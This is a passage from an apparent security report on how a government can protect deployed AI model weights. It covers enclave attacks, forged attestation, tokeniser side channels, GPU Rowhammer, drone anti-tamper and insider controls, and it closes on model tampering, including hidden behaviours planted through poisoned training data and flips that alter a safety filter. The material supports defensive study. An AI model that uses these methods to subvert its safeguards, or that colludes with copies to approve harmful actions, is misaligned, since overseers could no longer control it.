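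Let *K* be the chip's memory key, *a* an address and *d* the data stored there. The encrypted value is

*c* = E(*K*, *a*, *d*),

which stays the same whenever the same data goes to the same address. An observer can't decrypt *c* but can recognise it when it comes back. If he can work out what the data was on some of those occasions, he can build a dictionary from encrypted values to real ones. This is enough to steal a signing key, because the values that a program reads while it signs something can depend on the bits of its key. The older Intel design included a further input that changed with every write, so repeated data looked different each time.

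Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used this weakness in WireTap and its successor, TEE.fail. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, instead uses an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address they are allowed to use.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on older DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, on DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on current DDR5 memory |
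| Equipment | Under €50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | The motherboard, and control of the host's software | The same | The same |
| Weakness | The chip doesn't detect redirected addresses | Repeated data looks the same when encrypted | The same as WireTap |
| What it gave the attacker | Reading and writing of protected memory | Intel attestation keys | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
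| Intel's reply | Out of scope; an optional mode on newer chips helps | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| AMD's reply | Out of scope, no fix planned | Not a target | Out of scope, no fix planned |

KU Leuven gives the price of its own device, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the price range for the first two attacks. Chuang and colleagues, who used second-hand parts, say the usual estimate for such equipment was about $170,000 before these attacks. A hostile state could always afford that, so the more useful result for a state is that TEE.fail worked on a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully trustworthy.

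The attacks are quick but need both physical access and control of the operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires the attacker to have compromised the operating system kernel. A technician could carry out the physical part and an administrator could compromise the kernel, or one person could do both if the ministry allows them both kinds of access.

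Intel did not assign a vulnerability number to either of the first two attacks. It recommends an optional integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as a defence against redirected addresses like those in Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the third attack also works on those generations, but does not change the company's position. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) likewise offers no fix for Battering RAM.

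Neither company could do much for servers already in use, because the encryption is built into the silicon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, doesn't expect a hardware fix soon either, partly because Intel dropped the stronger design for reasons that included speed. Companies sometimes fix firmware flaws even when their threat models exclude the attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for another attack that needed physical access, which AMD considered out of scope.

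### Why one stolen key endangers other machines

A ministry with a well-guarded server room can still be exposed to these attacks, because an attacker can extract an attestation key from a server they bought and use it against machines they have never physically accessed.

The attestation key's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine Intel chip, but not where the chip is or who has had physical access to it. If the key service accepts every genuine, updated chip, an unprotected computer that signs with the stolen attestation key can therefore pass attestation and obtain the key that decrypts the weights.

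Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of deception on real products. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Together, the two tricks let them run a language-model chat program outside any TEE and still pass NVIDIA's check. The GPU that signed the attestation worked correctly, but the chat program was running somewhere else.

The normal remedy for a stolen key is to revoke its certificate, which can happen only after someone discovers the theft. Chuang's team set up an automated service that issued fake attestations, and Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. Intel warned that a verifier using an old copy of the list would still accept the fakes. This makes the delay in importing lists to an air-gapped network more serious.

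In May 2026 a further attack removed the need for physical access on one family of processors. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Each of these chips holds a secret root seed, from which it derives a different signing key for every firmware version. Writing *s*₂₅₅ for the root seed, the chip calculates

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ),

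where H is again a hash function, which is practically impossible to reverse. Firmware of version 10 gets a key based on *s*₁₀. From that it can work out *s*₉ but not *s*₁₁, so an attacker who breaks old firmware can't pass it off as new.

Shen and Qin obtained the root seed itself, from which all the other values are derived. They first ran their own code on the chip's security processor through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD had protected the seed's permanent storage against reading but not properly against writing, which let them recover the seed. An attacker needs control of the host and its firmware, which an administrator can have remotely through the server's management controller. Updating the firmware doesn't restore trust in the chip's reports, because the attacker can forge a report for any firmware version. Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on Milan, so a ministry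 can avoid this particular attack by keeping Milan chips off its approved list.

That list should name individual chips as well as models. Sakurai proposes that each organisation sign a certificate for every processor it owns, based on the chip's unique identifier. The verifier then checks that the chip is genuine and that it belongs to the organisation. A key stolen from a server the organisation does not own fails the second check, because the key's certificate is tied to that server's chip. In Sakurai's trials the additional check took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for an alternative that uses a separate security chip. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in emulation. He works for Acompany, which has a confidential computing laboratory. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one meant for cloud companies.

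A ministry with a few hundred servers can easily keep such a list, but the list gives much less protection to the supplier in NVIDIA's design. If the supplier suspects the ministry itself, a certificate showing that the ministry owns the server doesn't help, because the ministry could attack a server on its own list. The supplier would have to rely on inspections, a contract or a third party who guards the machines.

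### What the host can learn without opening the case

An administrator can also get around a TEE without touching the hardware. The processor hides the contents of protected memory from the host, but the host still manages that memory and shares caches with the protected program. This often lets the host tell which parts of memory the program is using.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used this to recover prompts from virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. A tokeniser splits a prompt into tokens by looking up each word or part of a word in a large table. The position of each entry is public, so the sequence of positions the tokeniser visits reveals the text. The attack worked with two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and on all three generations of Intel processor that the team tried. It happens on the processor before the GPU starts work, so protecting the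 GPU does not prevent it.

This means the bribed administrator in the river example may be able to reconstruct the analyst's question without physical access to the server, if it is an Intel machine running an ordinary tokeniser. Confidential inference was supposed to prevent that. Hornetz and colleagues also built a tokeniser that makes the same pattern of memory accesses whatever the text. It covers Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and they judged the slowdown acceptable because inference still takes most of the time. They also suggest that software inside the TEE should watch for the unusual number of interruptions that the attack causes.

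Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak if its developers follow Intel's guidance. That is fair, but it leaves the fix to whoever writes the model server. A ministry should ask its supplier whether the tokeniser has been rewritten, because attestation confirms only that the approved version is running. AMD's *SNPeek* similarly treats a comparable set of leaks from AMD's confidential virtual machines as known and out of scope, but points to features in the newer Zen 5 processors that reduce some of them. Fixing the tokeniser also won't solve leakage during answer generation, which Forough and colleagues list as an open research problem.

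### Traffic that gives away the topic

An eavesdropper outside the server can also learn something about a chatbot's answers. Encryption hides the words of a message but normally not its length or timing, and chatbots send their answers in small pieces as they generate them. The eavesdropper can therefore see the size of each piece and the time between pieces, both of which depend on the text.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether this sequence reveals what a conversation is about. They put questions about the legality of money laundering to 28 commercial models, mixed in thousands of unrelated questions, and trained a classifier on the encrypted traffic. For many models, it separated the two groups almost perfectly. They then estimated how it would do if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the chosen topic, which is much harder because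 a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. They estimated that, for many models, the classifier could still find 5–20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms.

Finding a tenth of the conversations about bridging units would be enough for a spy who taps the line between two bases. To train a classifier, however, he would need examples of the same model's traffic, which are hard to get if the ministry has tuned its own model and runs it on a closed network. McDonald and Bar Or tried random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting dummy packets, each of which reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

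A ministry can go further by padding the traffic so that the line always carries the same amount of data, whether or not anyone is using it. For a thousand analysts, the line would have to carry the peak load of about 3.2 megabits per second around the clock. This is feasible, but it can undermine a limit on outgoing data, because a thief inside the enclave could replace the padding with pieces of the weights. The padding should therefore be added after the point where the limit is enforced.

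### Emissions that give away the weights

A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. TEMPEST shielding protects against a distant listener, not an attacker who holds the device. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that used these variations to recover weights from several small AI devices. The devices include NVIDIA's Jetson, which leaked the parameters of a real image-recognition model, and even an AMD-Xilinx unit that stores the model encrypted.

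Kurian and colleagues devised a defence for a product that customers can't modify, Google's Edge TPU. They train several versions of each layer of the model, different in their numbers but equivalent in function, and the device picks one version of each layer at random every time it runs. A model with 10 layers and 3 versions of each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. To measure the remaining leak, they compared recordings made with one fixed input (*f*) and with random inputs (*r*):

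*t* = (*μ*_f − *μ*_r) / √(*σ*_f²/*N*_f + *σ*_r²/*N*_r),

where *μ* is the average signal, *σ*² its variance and *N* the number of recordings. By convention, a score above 4.5 means that the device leaks. The random choice of layers increases the variance, which lowers *t*. In its strongest setting, the defence brought most of one network below 4.5 and changed the model's accuracy by less than 1%. The price is a larger and slower model, with both growing in proportion to the number of versions.

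The method is limited because, by the same formula, *t* doubles if the attacker makes four times as many recordings. A passer-by with a few minutes could not make enough, but someone who has captured the device can keep recording for a month. Kurian and colleagues also leave out attacks that read the memory directly or induce faults. The attacks they review are on small devices, so they are more relevant to drones than to data-centre GPUs.

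### Memory errors that ruin a model

In some memory chips, heavy use of one row of cells can disturb the charge in the next row and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an effect called *Rowhammer*. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed that it works on a GPU. They produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, and a single well-placed flip cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80% to 0.1%.

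One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. In the common 16-bit format, five bits hold the exponent, and changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates everything else in its layer.

The attacker in *GPUHammer* causes memory errors by running an ordinary program on the same GPU as the victim. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which repairs single errors. The Toronto team found that this reduced speed by up to 10% and memory capacity by about 6%. It saw no errors on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory. An error that destroys a model's accuracy is easy to notice, and reloading the weights removes it. Later attacks have been subtler. In 2026 the same group's *GPUBreach* used memory errors to corrupt the tables a GPU uses to find its data, and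 from there took control of the host computer. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, used an induced error to change the decision of a safety filter.

Confidential computing helps here because NVIDIA assigns each GPU in this mode to a single virtual machine, so the assistant no longer shares a GPU with a logistics chatbot. Error correction is another setting to verify, because an administrator could turn it off to gain some speed.

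### In a guarded data centre

Attaching an interposer in a ministry's own data centre is hard because the attacker has to get past the guards, open a particular server unnoticed, and have help from the server's software. It also leaves traces. The server has to stop while the attacker installs the device, and a system built for confidential inference can't load the model again without a new key. The ministry can have its key service withhold that key after any unexplained shutdown until somebody has looked inside the case. Tamper-evident seals and a switch that reports an open lid are cheap, and staff can be trained to recognise a strange part under a memory module.

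An attacker may prefer to install the device before the server is delivered. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM's interposer can stay inactive to avoid detection, so a repaired motherboard should get the same inspection as a new one. Sakurai's scheme relies on the organisation that runs the machines to deal with supply-chain tampering. Selling an old server also creates a risk if the ministry leaves its chip on the approved list, because the buyer can extract a key that the ministry's key service still accepts.

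Protection depends partly on the choice of hardware. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs do not encrypt the links between them when eight work together in protected mode, but its Blackwell GPUs do. A reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that someone with physical access could read data on the Hopper links, though equipment that understands the proprietary links may be hard to obtain. Thiergart and colleagues want future accelerators to have tamper protection for the cores and memory where data is unencrypted.

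TEEs are worth using in this setting. With a list of approved chips and a tokeniser that doesn't leak, an attacker who wants to copy the weights from memory has to send someone into the room for each server. This helps a lot against stolen passwords and hostile cloud staff, who may never come near the building. It helps much less against a technician and an administrator working together. The locks and the TEE can delay them, but only their colleagues are likely to catch them.

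### In a drone or field server

Suppose the ministry flies a drone over the river, carrying a small vision model that recognises bridging units, and the drone comes down on the neighbouring army's side. That army now has the hardware, a laboratory and as much time as it wants. It can try every attack described so far and wait for new ones.

Vendors have nonetheless promoted TEEs for places like this. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025, describes companies recommending them for servers at remote sites, where customers would worry about physical access. According to *YAVIN* (2026), once data leaves the processor of such a device, an attacker can probe the bus, tamper with the data, or recover it from memory chips cooled to retain it longer after the power goes off. Small devices often lack the server TEEs, and Arm's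 older TrustZone is still the usual choice there, according to Forough and colleagues. NVIDIA's white paper includes a legal notice that the company's products are not designed or warranted for military equipment. Such notices are routine, but they mean that a ministry would bear the loss if the protection failed.

An attacker who possesses a device can also choose to attack it when its protection is weakest. In March 2026 a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted an important key from an old Intel processor. Intel (2026) replied that he had physical access to the machine, that it lacked current updates, and that its manufacturer had left a recommended protection off. All three conditions may also apply to a captured drone that has spent two years in storage.

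*Anti-tamper* design assumes that the enemy will eventually hold the equipment. The US Defense Department defines its aim as preventing or delaying exploitation, and delay is often the more realistic goal. The usual methods are coatings that destroy the chip if someone removes them, sensors for light, pressure or drilling, and a fine mesh of wires around the circuit that triggers an erasure when it breaks. Level 3 of the FIPS 140-3 standard requires a device to erase its secrets when someone opens the cover. Level 4 adds protection against entry from any direction and against abnormal voltage or temperature. Engineers can wrap a module the size of a matchbox in this way, but wrapping an accelerator is much harder because it gives off a kilowatt of heat and needs air or liquid flowing past it.

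Erasure has to be fast and automatic, because a crew may fail to destroy everything and a drone has no crew. In 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The crew tried to destroy the equipment and papers on the way down, but they had not trained for it, and a later official review found that much had survived.

Encryption makes erasing the weights much faster. Overwriting a terabyte at 2 gigabytes per second takes more than eight minutes, whereas erasing the 256-bit key that decrypts it is almost instant. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the keys protecting a confidential virtual machine and its GPU are lost anyway when the machine shuts down or the GPU resets. Those keys are temporary, but the device also needs a key to decrypt the stored weights at startup, and its designers have to decide where to keep it.

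| Where the key is | If the device restarts in the field | If it loses contact | What a captor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a tamper-resistant chip on board | It works | It works | The key, if he can defeat the chip |
| Loaded before launch, held only in working memory | It is useless until it returns | It works | The key, if he gets to the memory while the power is on or soon after |
| Sent by radio at each start | It works if the link does | It works until the next restart | The same, plus a device that may ask for the key again |

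A ministry can also split the key. If the full key is *k* = *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR and *k*₁ is random, then neither part alone reveals anything about *k*. The drone can carry *k*₁ and get *k*₂ from the ground crew, who stop sending it as soon as they know the drone is lost.

Any automatic erasure will sometimes go off by mistake. If a hard landing or a cold night triggers it on 1% of flights, a unit that flies 200 missions a month will lose its model about twice a month. A drone that erases its key after ten minutes without contact is safer if captured, but an enemy can also disable it by jamming it for ten minutes. Commanders will tend to want a less sensitive trigger, which leaves more for a captor to find.

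The ministry is therefore safer if it decides in advance which losses it can tolerate. Each device should have its own keys, so that capturing one doesn't unlock the others. It should carry only the data for the current mission and a model that wasn't trained on classified reports. Even so, every drone in the fleet probably runs the same weights. Whoever extracts them from one drone can work out which camouflage works against the whole fleet, and erasing the remaining keys won't help. The ministry would have to train a replacement model and load it onto every drone.

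A TEE in the field still keeps out malware, a curious contractor and a thief who only wants to sell the parts. It mostly just delays a state laboratory. A delay of a few days may be enough to protect unit positions, which are soon out of date, but not model weights that the ministry intends to use for a year. If the ministry later recovers the drone, a valid attestation does not justify reconnecting it to the network, because anyone who had the drone for a week may have extracted its signing key.

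## Whether vetting and shared control can stop insiders

In a guarded data centre with good hardware protection, an attacker who wants a model's weights may need a technician and an administrator who are willing to work together. A ministry can make this less likely by vetting staff, monitoring them afterwards, limiting what each can access, and requiring two people for the most dangerous actions. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human weaknesses as a highly feasible route for every level of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Their study was about research ideas, though, and copying a model takes more deliberate effort, which gives a ministry more chances to stop it.

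### Clearances and continuous vetting

A security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust a person with secrets. In the US, applicants fill in a questionnaire, the SF-86, about their relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and past jobs. Investigators compare the answers with records and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. Some jobs also require a polygraph. An official decides whether anything in the file makes the applicant unreliable or easy to blackmail. Lying on the form is a crime, so applicants have more reason to be honest than they would on an ordinary job application.

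The government used to repeat background investigations only every five to ten years. Under *continuous vetting*, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records, so an arrest or a large new debt can raise an alert soon after it happens.

Screening is difficult because spies are rare. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph programme for 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the ten would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. Any other screening method with that accuracy would produce the same result. An agency can't dismiss 1,600 people to get rid of eight, so it has to investigate them all further or use a less sensitive test that misses more spies. Screening at hiring also can't detect applicants who will first consider betrayal years later.

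### Monitoring under Executive Order 13587

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after the army analyst Chelsea Manning gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. The order and the national policy that followed it require agencies that handle classified information to have an *insider-threat programme*. According to NIST's summary of the requirements, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, a senior official is responsible for the programme. It monitors what individual employees do on classified computers and trains staff to recognise warning signs. A central team combines the technical records with information from other offices, such as personnel files.

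Monitoring software can record which files a person opens, prints or copies to a drive. Analysts then look for departures from routine, such as an administrator who normally opens 20 documents a week and suddenly opens 2,000. Personnel files help because, according to NIST, compelling evidence shows that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as long-running resentment or conflict with colleagues. Using these files raises privacy concerns, so NIST says lawyers should be involved.

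Monitoring is better at catching bulk theft than small acts of sabotage. The bribed administrator in the river example needs to remove only three reports, which would not look unusual for someone whose job includes deleting files. A separate team should run the monitoring software, because if he runs it, he can tamper with it as easily as with the audit log.

### Need-to-know and escorts

A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets at a certain level. Under the *need-to-know* rule, they may see a particular document only if their work requires it.

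An AI assistant can easily reveal information to people who aren't allowed to see it. If its document search runs with the assistant's own broad access rights, the assistant may answer a logistics clerk's question from a report that the clerk isn't allowed to open. The search should therefore apply the clerk's rights before any text reaches the model. This doesn't work for a model that a ministry has trained further on secret reports, because what the model learned is spread through its weights. The ministry may need a separate model for each group of readers with the same access rights.

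Administrators often bypass need-to-know restrictions because they manage everyone's files. But they can back up and move files without reading them, so the ministry can encrypt the files and give the keys to someone else.

Visitors without the right clearance, such as repair technicians, need an escort who has that clearance and understands the work. The SL5 draft also requires a log of everything the visitor does.

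### Two people and a split key

*Dual authorisation* requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. US missile crews have long followed a similar rule, with two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both. On a computer, the simplest version is software that waits for a second approval, but whoever administers the software may be able to switch the rule off.

Cryptography can enforce the rule more reliably by splitting a key so that no single person has it. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number *k*. A computer picks a random number *a* and gives custodian number *i* the share

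*s*ᵢ = *k* + *a* × *i* (mod *p*),

where *p* is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. The shares are points on a line. Two points determine the line, which gives *k*, but infinitely many lines pass through one point.

Suppose *p* = 11, *k* = 4 and *a* = 3. Custodian 1 gets 7 and custodian 2 gets 10. Together they can calculate 2 × 7 − 10 = 4, which is the key. Custodian 1 alone knows only that *k* + *a* leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, which is possible for every value of *k*. Real keys are too large to guess. Any two custodians can recover the key, so the ministry isn't locked out of its model if one custodian is ill.

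The key is most exposed when two custodians combine their shares. If they do so on an ordinary server, its administrator can copy the key and use it alone from then on. They should combine the shares inside a sealed hardware module, or use a scheme in which each custodian's device does part of the decryption, so the whole key never exists in one place.

A split key also protects only actions that require the key. NIST lets each organisation choose which actions need two people, and the SL5 draft emphasises operations involving the most sensitive models and their keys. NIST warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous when safety depends on an immediate response. If the river assistant crashes at three in the morning during a border incident, recovery has to wait until two custodians are available.

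### The SL5 draft's five staff tiers

The SL5 draft sorts a company's jobs into five *sensitivity levels* (SenL-1 to SenL-5) according to the access each job gives. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government questionnaire.

| Tier | Checks beyond the questionnaire | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1: ordinary company access | Rescreening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
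| SenL-2 | More frequent rescreening as the tiers rise | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | As above | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel; accepting dual authorisation |
| SenL-5: custodians of the weights | The same interviews; rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

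Monitoring also gets stricter, from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lowest level to close observation of how custodians use the most sensitive systems. When two people authorise an operation on the weights, at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian.

The rules for secure rooms may conflict with the aim of keeping the top tier small. Staff can reach the isolated network only from inside these rooms, and only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Taken literally, these rules would require a SenL-5 colleague to escort a SenL-4 researcher all day. A company would have to employ many escorts or promote many researchers, and either would increase the number of people it has to trust completely.

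### How much a second person helps

Suppose a large programme has 200 custodians, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal. If any one of them can copy the weights alone, the programme is in danger when at least one is disloyal, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

If copying takes two people, at least two must be disloyal. The chance of that is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹ ≈ 1.7%.

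The second person therefore cuts the risk to about a tenth. The risk may be lower still, because two disloyal custodians also have to find each other and work the same shift. Two hundred people form 19,900 possible pairs, so if the ministry pairs them at random, a particular two will be together about once in 19,900 pairings. For this reason, NIST recommends considering rotation of the duty.

Having fewer custodians helps even more. With 20 instead of 200, the chance of at least one disloyal custodian is about 2%, and the chance of at least two is about 0.02%, roughly a ninetieth of the chance with 200.

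### When custodians are not independent

These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that each custodian's disloyalty is independent of the others'. A state that has recruited one custodian can make that assumption false, because it can ask him which of his colleagues are in debt or angry with their managers.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state targets the team. If it does, each of the 200 custodians has a 1 in 100 chance of giving in, and if it doesn't, all of them stay loyal. Each custodian's overall chance of disloyalty is still 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one disloyal custodian falls to about 9%, but the chance of at least two rises to 6%. Requiring a second person now removes only about a third of the risk, and vetting each custodian separately would not reveal the difference.

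Someone who can coerce one custodian by threatening their family can probably coerce two. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, warned that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. The ministry can keep custodians' names secret and impose a delay between approval and action so that a frightened custodian has time to raise the alarm.

Two-person control can fail if both custodians approve requests through the same login system, because its administrator may be able to reset both passwords and approve as each of them. If an intruder has a 3% chance of taking over that system in a given year, the risk of unauthorised approval that year is at least 3%, however loyal the custodians are. Keeping the shares on separate devices with separate administrators is safer. AI agents with administrator rights raise the same problem, because two copies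 of one model could share a flaw and approve each other's work.

### Four cases

| Case | What the insider could reach | Main control that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor, 2013 | Secret files far beyond his own work | Limits on what one administrator could copy alone |
| Jack Teixeira, US Air National Guard, 2023 | Top Secret intelligence reports | Need-to-know, and supervisors' duty to report warning signs |
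| Linwei Ding, Google engineer, 2022–23 | Designs and software for Google's AI computing systems | Monitoring of copied files |
| Microsoft's engineers in China, until 2025 | Defense Department cloud systems, through an escort | Escorts who could judge the commands they typed |

Snowden held a Top Secret clearance and had worked as a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. Executive Order 13587 was more than a year old when his leaks began in 2013. The House intelligence committee later estimated that he took 1.5 million documents. According to an NSA memo to Congress, a colleague typed his password at Snowden's computer, and Snowden captured it, which gave him access to more material. Reuters reported in 2013 that the site had not yet installed the newest leak-detection software.

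The NSA responded with a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90%. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had still not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

Teixeira was a 21-year-old computer technician with a Top Secret clearance. He posted intelligence about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to a Discord chat group, first as typed text and later as photographs of printed documents. The Air Force's inspector general found that his unit let technicians read intelligence to help them understand its mission. Supervisors had seen him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop, but did not fully report what they knew to security officials. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a court sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

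Dual authorisation for sensitive operations would probably not have stopped Teixeira, because he only read and printed documents. An AI assistant that can summarise everything on the network would give someone in his position more to take.

Ding's case is the closest to the theft of a model. He was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of Google's trade secrets for China's benefit (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026, *AI Security Priorities*). The stolen pages included designs for custom hardware and software for training advanced AI. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in the US, so the entry records suggested he was at work.

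### What the government did about digital escorts

There is no public evidence that Microsoft's engineers in China stole data through the "digital escorts" who typed in the engineers' commands. ProPublica reported that one team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of requests a month, and that a job advertisement for escorts offered pay starting at $18 an hour. It later reported that the security plan Microsoft gave the Defense Department mentioned escorted access but not that the engineers were in China, so the officials who accepted the plan might not have known where the engineers were.

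Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a two-week review in July 2025. In August he said that the arrangement had ended, sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, and announced an outside audit of the programme and a separate department investigation. In September the department changed its rules for cloud companies. They may no longer use staff from hostile countries on its systems, escorts for other foreign staff must have the necessary technical skills, and companies must keep detailed logs. In December Congress passed a law banning access from China and other hostile countries.

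The requirement for technical skill is the most useful part for a ministry that runs AI. A skilled escort might notice a harmful command from anyone, including an engineer recruited by an adversary in a country that a ban doesn't cover. But people with this skill can usually earn much more as engineers.

### Colleagues who help without knowing it

The probability calculation counts only disloyal custodians, but loyal colleagues played a part in several of these cases. One lent Snowden a password, another scanned Ding's badge, and the escorts typed commands that many of them could not assess.

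Suppose a loyal approver misses three in ten harmful requests. If there is an 18% chance that at least one custodian is disloyal, there is about a 5% chance that a disloyal custodian exists and gets a first harmful request approved. That is about three times the 1.7% chance of having two disloyal custodians.

A bribed administrator who wants to delete three reports could hide them in a request to delete 412 outdated files and ask a busy colleague to approve it. The approval screen should therefore list exactly what will change, and the approver should come from a team that knows what the files are for. The ministry can also slip in harmless test requests that approvers ought to refuse and count how many get through. If three in ten do, its two-person rule is much weaker than it looks.

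### Whether companies can vet their own staff

Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies need help from governments. Ordinary commercial checks cover criminal records and past employment but can't reveal contact with a foreign intelligence service or vulnerability to blackmail. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at US technology companies. Anthropic says in its filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there too.

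State law can make deeper checks harder. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a California law requires an employer that hires an outside investigator to tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A spy could use that copy to learn what the company suspects. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. The article suggests letting the government do the sensitive part of the vetting and give the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state procedures for a few defined jobs.

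In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days from 5 June to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting, but the memorandum does not require it.

The argument against relying on government vetting is that Snowden, Teixeira and the digital escorts all had clearances. In each case the organisation gave a cleared person too much access or supervised the work badly, and a company can fix either problem without new legal powers. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not include them in the ten most important priorities.

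Strict vetting can also be disruptive. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US were born or educated abroad. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. The company couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign staff, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Checks based on a person's contacts and conduct, and scaled to the access their job gives them, would cause much less disruption.

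Recent events at OpenAI support both sides. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026) reports that he had joined in 2025. A deeper background check might have raised concerns, if there was anything to find. But Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had been raising concerns about security practices since before late 2022, which suggests that the company could have done more with the powers it already had. Constantin reports that OpenAI now has turnstiles and screened-off areas in its offices.

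Companies can probably protect their weights from an employee acting alone by limiting access and splitting keys. They are much less likely to detect a recruitment campaign by a foreign state, because the evidence is often in intelligence files they can't see. A two-person rule is also weakest against such a campaign, so government help would matter most at SL5, the highest security level.

A ministry can vet its own staff but may know little about the people who train the model it buys. The AI security section of the U.S. Congress's 2026 defence act, Section 1513, mentions insider threats only in relation to the Defense Department's own workforce. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would require suppliers of the most significant models to report any foreign attempt to gain access through insiders within 72 hours of discovering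 it. But discovery can take a long time. Google found Ding's first uploads about a year and a half after he made them.

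## Whether a government can tell that a model has not been altered

An insider who can copy a model can often change it too. Theft doesn't affect the answers the ministry's own copy gives, but an altered model can give wrong answers to people who have no reason to doubt it. If it does so rarely enough, they may never find out.

An attacker could alter the river assistant in four ways. He could edit the weights of the approved model, or run a different model in its place, perhaps a smaller, cheaper one. He could leave the model alone and change the standing instructions or the filters around it. Or he could insert a hidden behaviour during training, before the ministry receives the model.

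| Change | Who can make it | Signed hash | Attestation | Recomputing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited weights | Administrator; person with physical access | Detects it, if the server checks the file at every start | Detects it, if the approved program checks the weights | Usually detects it |
| Substituted model | Administrator; cloud operator | As above | As above | Detects it |
| Altered instructions or filters | Administrator | Detects it only if the signature covers them | Detects it only if the measurement covers them | Detects it, if the checking machine has its own approved copies |
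| Hidden behaviour from training | Supplier; anyone who can plant training data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A tenant on the same machine can occasionally corrupt weights by inducing memory errors. A remote user normally can't make any of the first three changes but may be able to make the fourth, because models learn from public web pages that anyone can write.

### What a signature covers

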